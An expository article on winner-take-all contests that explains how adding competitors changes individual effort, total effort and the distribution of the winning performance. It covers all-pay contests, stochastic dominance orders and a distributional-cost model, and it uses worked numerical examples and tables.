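# How additional competitors change effort and winning performance in winner-take-all contests

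## Contests, effort and the distribution of the winning performance

A winner-take-all contest is a competition in which the highest performance earns the whole prize, while every contestant, including the winner, uses their own resources to compete. *When Everyone Can Submit* (2026), a paper on contests with a shortlist, defines it as a contest in which one prize is positive and all the others are zero. A café owner who collects thirty logo designs and pays for one of them runs such a contest, as does a firm where six managers compete for one senior post. Patents work in much the same way, since the first inventor gets the exclusive right and the runner-up gets nothing for years of laboratory work. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) gives the further example of the Netflix Prize, an open competition for a better film-recommendation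 algorithm. Some 40,000 teams registered for it, though many were never active.

If a seventh manager joins the six, the firm has one more chance of an outstanding candidate. But each of the original six faces one more rival, and may respond by working less hard, working harder or taking more risks. Economists have worked out the consequences for many kinds of contest. Depending on the contest, an additional competitor can raise the winning performance, lower it, or make poor outcomes rarer while making very good ones worse.

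### Effort, performance and equilibrium

Effort is what a contestant chooses, such as hours worked or research spending, and the contestant bears the cost of it whether or not they win. Performance is what the judge compares. In an all-pay contest, performance equals effort, so the highest effort wins for certain. In a rank-order tournament, performance also depends on luck. Ryvkin and Drugov call performance "output" and write it as e + X, where e is the contestant's effort, which costs c(e), and X is a random shock independent of the other contestants' shocks. The prize is set to 1, so costs are in units of the prize and a contestant's expected payoff is the probability of winning minus c(e).

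A race fits the same model once time is converted into performance. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) turns a breakthrough time t into the performance 1/(1 + t), so the earliest inventor has the highest performance. If t is measured in years, an immediate breakthrough scores 1, a breakthrough after one year scores 1/2, and no breakthrough scores 0.

Nobody knows a performance in advance, so the theory uses its cumulative distribution function (cdf), F(x), which is the probability that the performance is at most x. A quantile is the performance level that corresponds to a given probability. *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (Guéant, 2026) defines the quantile at u as the smallest x for which F(x) is at least u. For example, if a designer's entry scores 60 points or fewer with probability 0.9, and F(x) is below 0.9 for every lower score, the 0.9 quantile is 60.

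Performance can be uncertain even where luck plays no part, because contestants may randomise their effort. A rival whose effort is predictable is easy to beat by exerting slightly more. Whitmeyer lets each contestant choose an entire probability distribution of performance, at a cost. The ordinary all-pay contest is the special case in which the cost of a distribution is the average cost of the effort levels drawn from it.

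In a symmetric equilibrium, identical contestants use the same strategy and none of them gains by changing it alone. F_n denotes the cdf of one contestant's performance in the symmetric equilibrium with n contestants. With n + 1 contestants, the same people may behave differently, which would give their performance a different cdf, F_{n+1}.

### The best of n performances

The winning performance is the highest of the n performances, and it is at most x exactly when all n of them are at most x. If the performances are independent, the probability of that is the product of n equal factors:

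P(winning performance ≤ x) = F_n(x)^n.

If three contestants each independently have a 90% chance of scoring 60 points or less, the chance that all three do is 0.9³, or 72.9%. The sponsor therefore sees at least one score above 60 about 27% of the time, compared with 10% with a single contestant.

Brown University's lecture notes *Order Statistics and Revenue Equivalence* (2025) work through the case of uniform draws, where every level between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In this case F(x) = x, and the best of n draws has cdf x^n, density n·x^(n−1) and mean n/(n + 1), which is the integral of n·x^n from 0 to 1. The mean is 1/2 for one draw, 2/3 for the best of two and 3/4 for the best of three. Going from n to n + 1 draws raises the mean by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so the third draw adds 1/12 and the eleventh adds only 1/132.

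If behaviour does not change, the extra contestant raises every quantile of the winning performance, not only the average. The extra contestant multiplies the winner's cdf by F(x), which never exceeds 1, so the cdf cannot increase. For uniform draws, going from two contestants to three raises the winner's 0.1 quantile from 0.32 to 0.46, the median from 0.71 to 0.79 and the 0.9 quantile from 0.95 to 0.97. Here the extra contestant mainly makes a poor winning performance less likely.

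This argument relies on performances being independent. If the same vague brief hurts all the entries for a design prize, their performances are correlated, and one more entry adds less to the expected winning performance. If all performances are always equal, another entry adds nothing.

The winner's expected performance also depends more heavily on the top of the distribution than average performance does. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) gives the winner's expected performance as the integral of n·x·F(x)^(n−1) with respect to F, whereas average performance is the integral of x alone. With ten contestants, the weight n·F(x)^(n−1) is 10 at the top of the range and about 0.02 at the median. Replacing a middling attempt with no attempt therefore barely changes the winner's expected performance, while making the best attempts slightly less ambitious lowers it a lot.

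### When the contestants respond

Comparing two contests at every level requires first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another if it is at least as high at every quantile or, equivalently, if its cdf is nowhere larger. For example, suppose two outcomes are equally likely in each of two contests, and the winning design is worth 4 or 6 in the first and 4 or 8 in the second. The second distribution dominates the first because its lower half is the same and its upper half is higher.

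Applied to entry, the definition gives an exact test. One more contestant raises the winning performance in first-order stochastic dominance if

F_{n+1}(x)^{n+1} ≤ F_n(x)^n for every x.

The test can be met even if individual performance falls somewhat. Taking the (n+1)th root of both sides gives F_{n+1}(x) ≤ F_n(x)^(n/(n+1)). Suppose each of two contestants surpasses some standard half the time. If a third joins, the sponsor is no worse off at that standard as long as each of the three still surpasses it 37% of the time. If there are instead ten contestants who each surpass the standard half the time, and an eleventh joins, each must still surpass it about 47% of the time, so in a large field a small drop in individual performance can undo the benefit of entry.

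The test can fail in two ways. The inequality may be reversed at every x, so that entry lowers the winning performance across the whole distribution. Or the two cdfs may cross, so that entry makes the winner more likely to exceed some performance levels and less likely to exceed others, and the mean winning performance can rise or fall.

Calculations with hypothetical behaviour illustrate these points. At first there are two contestants, whose performances are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Their mean performances sum to 1, and the winner's performance averages 0.667. A third contestant then enters, and all three perform in one of the following ways.

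| Performance of each of the three | Mean of each | Sum of the means | Mean of the winner | Winner compared with the best of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1, as before | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0.750 | Higher at every quantile |
| Cdf √x on 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.600 | Lower at every quantile |
| Uniform on 0 to 0.95 | 0.475 | 1.425 | 0.713 | Cdfs cross: higher mean, worse at the top |
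| Zero with probability 1/2, otherwise uniform on 0 to 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.797 | Cdfs cross: higher mean, worse at the bottom |
| Uniform on 0 to 0.8 | 0.400 | 1.200 | 0.600 | Cdfs cross: lower mean, worse at the top |

When a third competitor joins two equal rivals who fully control their performance, and whose effort is proportional to it, the cdf of each competitor's performance changes from x to √x. The winner's cdf then changes from x² to x^1.5, which is larger at every x between 0 and 1, so the winning performance tends to be lower.

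If adding a third contestant trims the range of performance to 0.95, the winner's mean performance still rises, but the larger contest no longer first-order dominates the smaller one. The winner's cdf is x² with two contestants and (x/0.95)³ with three, and the two curves cross at about 0.86. A sponsor who needs a quality of at least 0.5 gets it with probability 0.85 from three contestants and 0.75 from two. A sponsor who needs at least 0.9 does better with two contestants, where the probability is 0.19 rather than 0.15.

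### What the sponsor wants from the winner

A sponsor who needs a minimum quality q cares only about the probability that the winner exceeds it, 1 − F_n(q)^n. One distribution of the winning performance first-order dominates another when every such sponsor, whatever their q, finds it at least as good. Equivalently, the expected value of every increasing function is at least as high under the dominant distribution, so everyone who prefers more to less also finds it at least as good (Navarro and Zapata, 2025, *Stochastic dominance of sums of risks under dependence conditions*).

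First-order stochastic dominance is so demanding that it leaves many pairs of contests unranked. *Nonparametric two-sample tests for increasing convex order* (2009) points out that it can never rank two different distributions with the same mean. When the cdfs cross, a weaker ranking may still apply.

A sponsor who uses only the best entry, and who already has a design worth t, gains X − t from a winner worth X if that is positive and nothing otherwise. One distribution of X is larger than another in the increasing convex order if it gives at least as high an expected gain for every t. Guéant gives two equivalent definitions. The first requires the larger distribution to give at least as high an expected value for every increasing convex function, which represents the valuation of someone who prefers higher values and likes risk. The second requires the integral of its quantiles from u to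 1 to be at least as large for every u between 0 and 1.

Suppose one contest produces a winner worth 4 or 6 and another produces a winner worth 2 or 10, each with equal odds. Neither first-order dominates the other, because the first is more likely to yield at least 4 but only the second can yield 10. The second is higher in the increasing convex order, however. A sponsor with no fallback expects 6 from the second contest and 5 from the first. With a fallback worth 5, the sponsor's expected gains over the fallback are 2.5 and 0.5, and with a fallback worth 8 they are 1 and 0.

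Navarro and Zapata describe both orders by the amount that must be added to an outcome from the lower distribution to obtain the higher one. For first-order dominance, this amount is never negative. For the increasing convex order, it may sometimes be negative, but its average given the initial outcome must be at least zero. First-order dominance therefore implies the increasing convex order, which in turn implies a mean at least as high. Whitmeyer describes a rise in the increasing convex order as higher mean but riskier output. This is the usual case of interest, though a first-order improvement is also a rise in this order and need not add risk.

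A single crossing and a higher mean are therefore not enough, because it also matters which distribution is better at the top. *Variance Contracts* (2020) states the standard criterion, due to Karlin and Novikoff. If two cdfs cross once, and the distribution with more weight at both extremes has at least as high a mean, then that distribution is higher in the increasing convex order. The three contestants who gamble on zero or a range up to 1.5 satisfy this criterion. Although their winner is worth nothing one time in eight, a sponsor with any fallback does at least as well with them as with the original two. The three whose range stops at 0.95 do not satisfy it, despite their higher mean. A sponsor with a fallback of 0.9 gains 0.004 on average from their winner, compared with 0.010 from the better of the original two. When the range stops at 0.8, the criterion favours the smaller contest,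 which has a higher mean and is also better at the top.

### Four quantities

Much of the confusion about whether competition "increases effort" comes from failing to distinguish between individual effort, total effort, total cost and winning performance. Economists call a fall in individual effort under stronger competition the discouragement effect, and it can occur alongside almost any change in the other three.

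Total effort is the number of contestants times their average effort, so it can rise with more contestants even if each one exerts less. In a Tullock contest, a contestant's chance of winning is their effort raised to a power r, divided by the sum of all contestants' efforts raised to the same power. With linear costs, Ryvkin and Drugov give individual effort as r(n − 1)/n² and total effort as r(n − 1)/n, where n is the number of contestants. As n grows from two, individual effort falls and total effort rises.

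Total cost equals total effort only if each unit of effort costs the same. For example, if the cost of effort is c(e) = e²/2, replacing two contestants at effort 0.5 with three at effort 0.4 raises total effort from 1.0 to 1.2 but lowers total cost from 0.25 to 0.24. In a symmetric equilibrium, each contestant wins with probability 1/n and, if zero effort costs nothing, won't accept an expected cost above 1/n of the prize. Total expected cost therefore can't exceed the prize, while total effort has no such limit.

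None of these sums determines the winning performance. If performance equals effort, as in an all-pay contest, the three contestants with cdf √x supply the same expected total effort as the original two, but their winning performance is lower at every quantile. The best choice of contest can therefore depend on the sponsor's goal. *When Everyone Can Submit* treats the highest performance and the total performance as separate objectives. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) finds that, in its model, a winner-take-all contest with two contestants maximises the expected highest effort, while maximising total effort leads to a wider class of contests with several equal prizes.

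Luck further weakens the link between effort and the winning performance. In a rank-order tournament where n identical contestants all choose effort e_n, the contestant with the highest random shock wins, and the winning performance is e_n plus that shock. Adding a contestant raises every quantile of the highest shock but may lower e_n. The winning performance passes the entry test only if effort falls by no more than the smallest of these quantile gains.

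## Equal rivals who fully control their performance

In a contest without luck, an additional equal rival lowers the winning performance at every quantile if all contestants use the same strategy. The standard model is the all-pay contest. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) lists lobbying, political campaigns, R&D races and job promotions among the model's applications.

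Each of n contestants faces the same cost c(x) of reaching performance x. The cost starts at c(0) = 0, rises continuously and reaches 1, the value of the prize, at some finite performance. Nobody gains from exceeding this break-even performance, because the prize would not cover the cost even if they were sure to win. The contestants know all this and choose their performances simultaneously, and a random draw settles any tie.

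### Why contestants randomise

Suppose three contestants compete for a prize worth 1, each exerts effort 0.2, and effort costs its own amount. Each wins a third of the time, for an expected payoff of 1/3 − 0.2, or about 0.13. But a contestant who raises effort to 0.201 while the others stay at 0.2 wins for certain and earns 0.799. Contestants have the same incentive to exert slightly more at every shared effort that costs less than the prize. At a shared effort that costs as much as the prize, everyone loses money on average and would rather do nothing.

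Unequal fixed efforts can't be an equilibrium either. A sole leader can reduce their effort and still win, as long as it stays above the runner-up's. If several contestants share the lead, they face the same problem as the three contestants above. So there is no equilibrium in which everyone's effort is predictable.

Contestants must therefore randomize their effort. Baranski and Goel (2025), in *The effect of competition in contests*, show that in a symmetric equilibrium no single effort level can have positive probability. If one did, all the contestants would sometimes tie there, and a tiny increase in effort would turn a tie into a win. The range of efforts can't have a gap either, because a contestant at the top of the gap could drop to the bottom, win just as often and exert less effort.

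The range must also start at zero, because a contestant who exerts the lowest effort in the range is certain to lose and would waste any effort above zero. Zero effort has a payoff of zero, and contestants randomise only among efforts with equal expected payoffs, so every effort in the range has an expected payoff of zero.

A contestant with effort x wins if all n − 1 rivals fall below x, which happens with probability F_n(x)^(n−1). Setting the expected payoff to zero gives

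F_n(x)^(n−1) = c(x), and therefore F_n(x) = c(x)^(1/(n−1)).

With two contestants and cost equal to effort, F_2(x) = x, so effort is uniform between 0 and 1. An effort of 0.36 wins with probability 0.36 and costs 0.36, so its expected payoff is zero. With three contestants, F_3(x) = √x, so each rival's effort falls below 0.36 with probability 0.6. Both rivals fall below it with probability 0.36, so an effort of 0.36 again has an expected payoff of zero.

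### What another equal rival changes

Each additional contestant lowers individual effort at every quantile. The cdf of effort is c(x)^(1/(n−1)), and its exponent falls from 1 with two contestants to 1/2 with three and 1/3 with four. Because c(x) is less than 1 below the break-even effort, a smaller exponent raises the cdf. When cost equals effort, median effort is 0.5 with two contestants, 0.25 with three and 0.125 with four. With ten contestants, each spends less than 1% of the prize about 60% of the time and more than half the prize only 7% of the time.

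The winner's cdf is therefore

F_n(x)^n = c(x)^(n/(n−1)).

Here the exponent is 2 with two contestants, 3/2 with three and 4/3 with four, and it approaches 1 as the field grows. So the winner's cdf also rises with n, and the entry test fails at every performance level between zero and the break-even effort. This holds whether the cost curve bends up or down. When cost equals effort, for example, the probability that the winner exceeds 0.5 is 75% with two contestants, 65% with three and 54% with ten.

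The extra attempt makes up for some of the lost effort, but never all of it. In equilibrium, F_n(x)^(n−1), the cdf of the best rival's performance, must equal c(x) for any n. Each contestant therefore faces a best rival with the same distribution of performance, however many rivals there are. The winning performance is the higher of the best rival's performance and the contestant's own. Entry leaves the distribution of the best rival's performance unchanged but lowers the contestant's own performance, so the winning performance falls.

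Integrating 1 minus the cdf gives the means. When cost equals effort, mean individual effort is 1 − (n−1)/n = 1/n, so mean total effort is always 1. The mean winning performance is 1 − (n−1)/(2n−1) = n/(2n−1). This is 2/3 for two contestants, 3/5 for three and 4/7 for four, and it falls towards 1/2 as n grows.

When c(x) = x², average total effort is instead 2n/(n+1), which rises with n, while the average winning performance is 2n/(3n−1), which still falls. When c(x) = √x, both fall as n grows.

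| Contestants | Total effort, c = √x | Winner, c = √x | Total effort, c = x | Winner, c = x | Total effort, c = x² | Winner, c = x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.429 | 1 | 0.600 | 1.500 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.400 | 1 | 0.571 | 1.600 | 0.727 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 0.357 | 1 | 0.526 | 1.818 | 0.690 |
| Limit of a very large field | 0.500 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 0.667 |

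Total effort responds differently because entry doesn't change total expected cost. Expected payoffs are zero, so each contestant's expected cost is exactly 1/n, and these costs sum to 1. Entry changes only how much effort contestants exert for that total cost. If costs are convex, meaning that each further unit of effort costs more than the last, smaller efforts cost less per unit. At c(x) = x², four efforts of 0.4 cost as much as one effort of 0.8 but add up to twice as much effort.

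Additional competitors raise total effort when costs are convex and lower it when costs are concave. In equilibrium, the chance of winning at each effort level equals the cost of that effort, so total spending has the same distribution across effort levels as the winning effort. Total effort is therefore the expected value of x/c(x), where x is the winning effort and c(x) is its cost. Entry lowers the winning effort, which raises x/c(x) when costs are convex and reduces it when they are concave.

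When the cost of effort x is x², adding a third contestant raises total effort by an eighth but lowers the mean winning performance from 0.80 to 0.75. A teacher who wants the whole class to learn may therefore welcome a larger field, while a sponsor who will use only the best design should not.

### More unequal prizes and larger contests

Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) give the best-known general treatment of this discouragement effect in *Turning Up the Heat*. They assume identical contestants with convex effort costs, and allow the sponsor to award several prizes. They prove that adding contestants, making the prizes more unequal, or multiplying the numbers of contestants and prizes by the same factor always discourages effort. They conclude that softer grading curves and less high-powered promotion systems can raise output as well as reduce inequality.

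The result on new contestants holds even without convex costs. If another rival arrives and the sponsor adds no prize, a contestant who beats each rival with a given probability can only get a worse rank, so their expected winnings can only get worse too. Those winnings must still cover the cost of a given effort, so that effort must now beat each rival more often, which requires the rivals to exert less effort. The same argument covers contests with several prizes.

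The result on unequal prizes does require convexity. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023) reproduce the proof in *Choosing Your Own Luck*. Expected payoffs are zero, so each contestant's expected cost is 1/n however the sponsor divides a total prize of 1. Moving money from a lower prize to a higher one makes low efforts less rewarding and high efforts more rewarding. Contestants respond by spreading out their efforts, so the new cdf crosses the old one once and has more weight at both extremes. If mean effort stayed the same or rose, the new distribution would be higher in the increasing convex order, and under convex costs its expected cost would exceed 1/n, so mean effort must fall. The same reasoning shows that mean effort must rise under concave costs and cannot change under linear costs.

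For example, if three contestants each have a cost of x² for effort x, a single prize of 1 produces a mean individual effort of 0.5. Splitting the prize equally between the top two raises the mean to 0.555. If the cost is √x instead, the same split lowers the mean from 0.2 to 0.133.

Even with convex costs, the softer contest can be worse for a sponsor who wants one excellent result. In the example with costs x², nobody competing for prizes of 1/2 will exert effort above 0.707, since the cost would exceed the prize. The mean winning performance is 0.67, compared with 0.75 when there is a single prize. In *Turning up the heat*, an earlier presentation of the joint work, Strack (2017) describes the loss of effort from more competition in terms of second-order stochastic dominance, the ranking shared by everyone who prefers more to less and dislikes risk. That ranking is more useful to an employer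 who needs steady work from the whole staff than to a sponsor who keeps only the best entry and so benefits from variation in performance.

Scaling up a contest discourages effort only if costs are convex. Suppose a firm has two divisions, each with two employees, and promotes the better employee in each. If each promotion is worth 1 and effort costs x², mean effort is 0.667. If the firm instead pools the four employees and promotes the best two, everyone's chance of promotion is still one half, but mean effort falls to 0.639. Pooling makes a moderately low effort less likely to win and a moderately high one more likely to, so employees choose very low and very high efforts more often. When costs are convex, this wider spread raises the average cost of any given mean effort. With linear costs, mean effort stays at 0.5, and with costs of √x it rises from 0.333 to 0.371. Fang and colleagues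 suggest that firms with convex effort costs can get more effort from employees by holding promotion contests within divisions.

### Equilibria in which some contestants stay out

So far all contestants have used the same strategy. Baye and colleagues prove that two equal contestants must do so, because their equilibrium is unique. Three or more equal contestants have only one symmetric equilibrium but a continuum of asymmetric ones. Earlier researchers had noticed only the asymmetric equilibria in which some contestants never compete.

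In each of these equilibria, at least two contestants randomise over the whole range. Each of the others has a threshold and exerts either no effort or an effort above it. The thresholds can take any value within the range.

Suppose three contestants each have a cost equal to their effort, and the third has a threshold of 1/4. The third contestant exerts no effort half the time. The other two have the cdf 2x for efforts up to 1/4, and all three have the cdf √x above that. A threshold of zero gives the symmetric equilibrium. If the threshold rises to 1, the third contestant never competes, and the other two behave as they would without the third.

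The inactive contestant has no reason to join in. Against two rivals who each choose an effort uniformly between 0 and 1, an effort of x wins a prize worth 1 with probability x². The expected winnings are therefore less than the effort when x is between 0 and 1, and equal to it when x is 1. Adding a contestant can thus leave the contest unchanged, and a sponsor who measures competition by the number of contestants would overstate it.

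Baye and colleagues show that all these equilibria give each contestant an expected payoff of zero and the same expected total effort, equal to the prize, but the winning performance differs. In the example, if the third contestant's threshold is b, the winner's cdf is x²/√b below b and x^1.5 above it, so the mean winning performance is 3/5 + b^(5/2)/15. This mean is 0.600 if all three play alike (b = 0), 0.602 if b = 1/4, and 0.667 if the third contestant stays out (b = 1).

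In equilibrium, three or more equal contestants can produce the same winning performance as two or a lower one, but not a higher one. Let F be the cdf of a contestant who randomises over the whole range. Indifference requires the product of the rivals' cdfs to equal c(x), so the winner's cdf is c(x)·F(x). At least one rival also uses F, and no cdf exceeds 1, so F(x) is at least c(x). The winner's cdf is therefore at least c(x)², its value with two contestants.

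The effect of entry into a larger field is less clear, because entry might change which equilibrium people play. Suppose three contestants use the same strategy, with a mean winning performance of 0.6 when cost equals effort. If a fourth enters and two of the four then stay out, the mean rises to 0.667. The withdrawals cause the increase, and the equilibrium conditions don't explain why entry would trigger them. Symmetric play seems the more natural assumption for strangers who enter a design competition, since an asymmetric equilibrium requires everyone to know who will hold back. When incumbents face a newcomer, it is easier to imagine everyone expecting the newcomer to stay out.

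### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Equal ability matters because it means no contestant has an advantage to protect. In an example by Baye and colleagues, one contestant values the prize at 2 and two others value it at 1. Expected total effort is 0.75 if only one of the weaker contestants competes and about 0.72 if both compete in the same way, so adding a weak rival can reduce even total effort.

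When contestants know their own ability but not their rivals', each contestant's effort does not necessarily fall steadily as the number of contestants grows. In *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) study a sponsor who admits only the ablest applicants, so being admitted is evidence that one's rivals are strong. Each contestant's effort may rise or fall as the sponsor admits more people, but it is highest when the sponsor admits everyone. In *Grading on a Curve, and other Effects of Group Size*, Andreoni and Brownback found that larger contests reduced effort among less skilled students and increased it among more skilled ones.

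A small amount of luck probably doesn't overturn the results for equal rivals. Baye and colleagues describe the all-pay contest as the limit of a Tullock contest as the power r grows without bound, and as the limit of several models with random performance as the randomness disappears. Ryvkin and Drugov show that when luck is substantial, how effort responds to additional competitors depends on the distribution of the luck.

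Letting contestants gamble with their performance can reverse the result for mean winning performance. In the model by Kim and colleagues, each contestant chooses an effort and may then add any gamble that keeps expected performance equal to effort and never takes performance below zero. With strictly convex costs, contestants no longer randomise their effort, because gambling gives them the same unpredictability at a lower expected cost. In equilibrium, each contestant exerts the effort e at which e·c′(e) = 1/n, where c′ is the marginal cost of effort. In a winner-take-all contest, performance then has the cdf (y/(n·e))^(1/(n−1)) for y between 0 and n·e.

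Suppose again that costs are x². Two contestants each exert effort 0.5 and gamble so that their performance is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. When a third joins, individual effort falls to 0.41, but the highest possible performance rises to 1.22. Mean winning performance rises from 0.667 to 0.735, whereas without the gambles it would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.75. However, the cdfs of winning performance cross at about 0.54, and for any level below that, the winner is more likely to fall short of it with three contestants than with two.

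Each contestant in this model has a positive expected payoff, 1/4 with two contestants and 1/6 with three. The zero-payoff condition that kept the best rival's distribution the same for every n therefore no longer applies. The best rival's performance is now uniformly distributed between 0 and n·e, a range that widens as the number of contestants grows.

The reversal depends on how the cost of a random performance is calculated. In the ordinary all-pay contest, a contestant who is equally likely to perform at 0.2 or 0.8 incurs the average of c(0.2) and c(0.8). In the gambling model with convex costs, the same contestant can exert 0.5 for certain, incur only c(0.5), and spread performance around that mean at no extra cost. Whitmeyer allows for further departures from averaging, in which the cost of making one performance level more likely depends on the rest of the distribution.

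## Rivals who choose a whole distribution of performance

In the ordinary all-pay contest, the cost of a random performance is the average of the costs of its possible levels, and adding another equal rival lowers the winning performance at every quantile. For many contestants, however, costs depend on the distribution of performance they choose and not on the result they get. A laboratory that hires twelve chemists for a year, for example, pays the same salaries whether the project fails or succeeds. With such costs, another rival can raise the high quantiles of winning performance while still lowering the low ones.

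Whitmeyer covers both kinds of cost by letting each contestant choose any distribution F of performance between 0 and 1, at a cost C(F). This cost is convex, meaning that an equal blend of two distributions costs no more than the average of the two. Contestants therefore have no reason to toss a coin between two distributions, since choosing the blend directly costs no more.

### Equal returns at every level in use

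Suppose a contestant makes performance x slightly more likely and zero performance slightly less likely. The marginal cost c_F(x) is the resulting increase in cost per unit of probability moved, which may depend on the rest of the distribution F. The marginal benefit is the chance of winning with x, which is F(x)^(n−1) when the n − 1 rivals all use F. The net marginal return at x is the marginal benefit minus the marginal cost.

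Whitmeyer proves that in a symmetric equilibrium every performance level in use has the same net marginal return, and no unused level has a higher one. Otherwise a contestant could gain by moving a little probability from a worse level to a better one. As in the all-pay contest, no single level can have positive probability. If better performance costs more, the range starts at zero, where both the chance of winning and the marginal cost are zero. The common return is therefore zero, and

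F_n(x)^(n−1) = c_{F_n}(x) at every level in use.

If the marginal cost c_F(x) doesn't depend on the contestant's chosen distribution F, this is the all-pay equilibrium. If it does, a new rival's entry has an extra effect, because contestants who respond by changing their distributions also change their marginal costs.

### The February proposition

Proposition 4.5 in the 4 February 2026 version of Whitmeyer's paper is a general result that entry lowers individual performance at every quantile. It assumes that the marginal cost of making performance x more likely is κ(x, F(x)), where F(x) is the contestant's probability of performing at x or below. The function κ is strictly increasing in x and never decreases in F(x).

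An additional contestant can't raise any quantile of an individual contestant's performance. To prove this, let Q_n(u) be the u quantile when there are n contestants. In equilibrium, κ(Q_n(u), u) = u^(n−1). With one more contestant, the right-hand side falls to u^n, while the second argument of κ is still u. Because κ is increasing in its first argument, Q_{n+1}(u) can't exceed Q_n(u).

The winning performance would then fall too. Multiplying both sides of the equilibrium condition by F_n(x) gives the winner's cdf:

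F_n(x)^n = F_n(x)·κ(x, F_n(x)).

The right-hand side increases with F_n(x), and by the proposition, entry raises F_n(x) at every x. The winner's cdf therefore also rises at every x, as in the all-pay contest.

However, the proposition's assumption is much narrower than it looks, because hardly any cost function has marginal costs of this form. If a contestant makes two small changes to a distribution, the final distribution and its total cost are the same in either order, so the second derivatives of the cost function must be symmetric.

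Suppose κ(x, q) = x(1 + q) and a contestant's performance is uniform between 0 and 1. The contestant plans to move 0.01 of probability from near zero to 0.8, and another 0.01 from near zero to 0.5. The marginal cost at 0.5 is initially 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Moving probability to 0.8 first lowers F(0.5) from 0.50 to 0.49, which cuts the marginal cost at 0.5 to 0.745. Moving probability to 0.5 first leaves F(0.8) unchanged, so the marginal cost at 0.8 stays the same. The total cost is therefore lower when the move to 0.8 comes first, even though the final distribution is identical, so no cost function can have these marginal costs.

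The general argument is similar. Let M(x) and N(x) be two small changes to the cdf, both zero at the ends of the range, and let k(x) be the derivative of κ with respect to its second argument, evaluated at F(x). The two orders give the same total cost only if

∫ k·(M·N′ − N·M′) dx = 0.

Integrating the first term by parts turns this condition into

∫ N·(2k·M′ + k′·M) dx = 0.

For this to hold for every N, the bracket must be zero everywhere, whatever M is. For any x, some M crosses zero at x with a non-zero slope, so k(x) must be zero. A smooth κ therefore can't depend on F(x), which means the cost is linear in the distribution and the proposition covers only the all-pay contest. The February version's theorem on prize inequality has the same problem, since it assumes a marginal cost of γ(x) + β(F(x)), which is a special case of κ.

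### A cost that depends on the average

A cost can pass this check and still not be linear in the distribution. One example depends on the distribution only through an average:

C(F) = Υ(∫γ dF).

Here γ(x) is the amount of some resource, such as staff time, that performance x requires. It starts at zero and increases with x. The integral, written z below, is the average requirement over the distribution. The function Υ (upsilon) converts this average into a cost. When Υ is strictly convex, each additional unit of average requirement costs more than the last, as it might for a firm that has to recruit from farther away to add staff.

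Making x more likely raises the average by γ(x) per unit of probability, and each unit of the average costs Υ′(z) at the margin. The marginal cost is therefore Υ′(z)·γ(x). It depends on F only through one number, z. If α_n denotes Υ′(z_n), the value in the equilibrium with n contestants, the equilibrium condition becomes

F_n(x)^(n−1) = α_n·γ(x).

Averaging both sides over one contestant's performance determines α_n. The left-hand side averages to the contestant's overall chance of winning, 1/n, and the right-hand side to α_n·z_n, so z_n·Υ′(z_n) = 1/n. When n rises, each contestant's average requirement z_n falls. If Υ is strictly convex, α_n also falls, because every contestant is on a flatter part of the cost curve.

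In the all-pay contest, the best rival's performance had the same distribution for every n. Here its cdf is α_n·γ(x), which falls as contestants enter, so each contestant faces a stronger best rival. But each contestant's own performance is typically weaker, and the best rival's improvement may or may not outweigh that decline.

Suppose Υ′(z) = 1 + 4z and γ(x) = 2x. With two contestants, z(1 + 4z) = 1/2, so z is 0.25 and α is 2. Each contestant's cdf is 4x, so performance is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.25. A performance of 0.1 wins with probability 0.4 and has a marginal cost of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A performance of 0.3 would win for certain, but its marginal cost is 1.2, so nobody chooses it.

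With three contestants, α drops to 1.758. The highest performance that contestants use, the x at which α_n·γ(x) reaches 1, rises from 0.25 to 0.284. Individual performance falls on average, and its median drops from 0.125 to 0.071, but the top 12% of its quantiles rise. So the conclusion of the February proposition does not hold for this cost, even for individual performance.

If u = F_n(x), then γ(x) = u^(n−1)/α_n, and the winner's u has density n·u^(n−1). The mean of γ at the winning performance is therefore n/((2n − 1)α_n).

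| Contestants | α_n | Mean of γ for one contestant | Mean of γ for the winner | Highest γ in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.000 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1.758 | 0.190 | 0.341 | 0.569 |
| 4 | 1.618 | 0.155 | 0.353 | 0.618 |
| 10 | 1.306 | 0.077 | 0.403 | 0.766 |
| Limit of a very large field | 1.000 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

Performance is half of γ in this example, so the mean winning performance rises from 0.167 with two contestants to 0.171 with three and 0.177 with four. These gains are small because larger changes in opposite directions partly offset each other. Adding a third contestant lowers roughly the bottom 46% of the winner's quantiles and raises the rest. The winner's 0.1 quantile falls from 0.079 to 0.061, the median hardly changes, and the 0.9 quantile rises from 0.237 to 0.265.

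With three contestants, the cdf of the winner's performance crosses the cdf with two only once, has more weight at both extremes and has a higher mean, so the distribution is higher in the increasing convex order. A sponsor who already has a design worth 0.2 expects to gain 0.018 from the winner with three contestants and 0.009 with two. But a sponsor who needs only a performance of 0.1 does better with two contestants, because the winner falls short 16% of the time with two and 21% of the time with three.

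Contestants also keep some of the prize, which they can't do in the all-pay contest. With two contestants, each has an even chance of the prize and pays 0.375, leaving an expected payoff of 0.125. The payoff falls to 0.072 with three contestants and 0.048 with four, while total expected cost rises from 0.75 to 0.78 and 0.81. In the all-pay contest, equal contestants already spend the whole prize between them, so entry can't increase the total. Here a new rival competes away part of the remaining surplus, and the extra spending supports the better performances at the top.

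### One crossing for every curved cost

The crossing is not peculiar to these numbers. At the winner's p quantile, γ equals p^((n−1)/n)/α_n. Setting this equal to the same expression for n + 1 contestants gives the share of the winner's quantiles that fall when one more contestant enters:

(α_{n+1}/α_n)^(n(n+1)).

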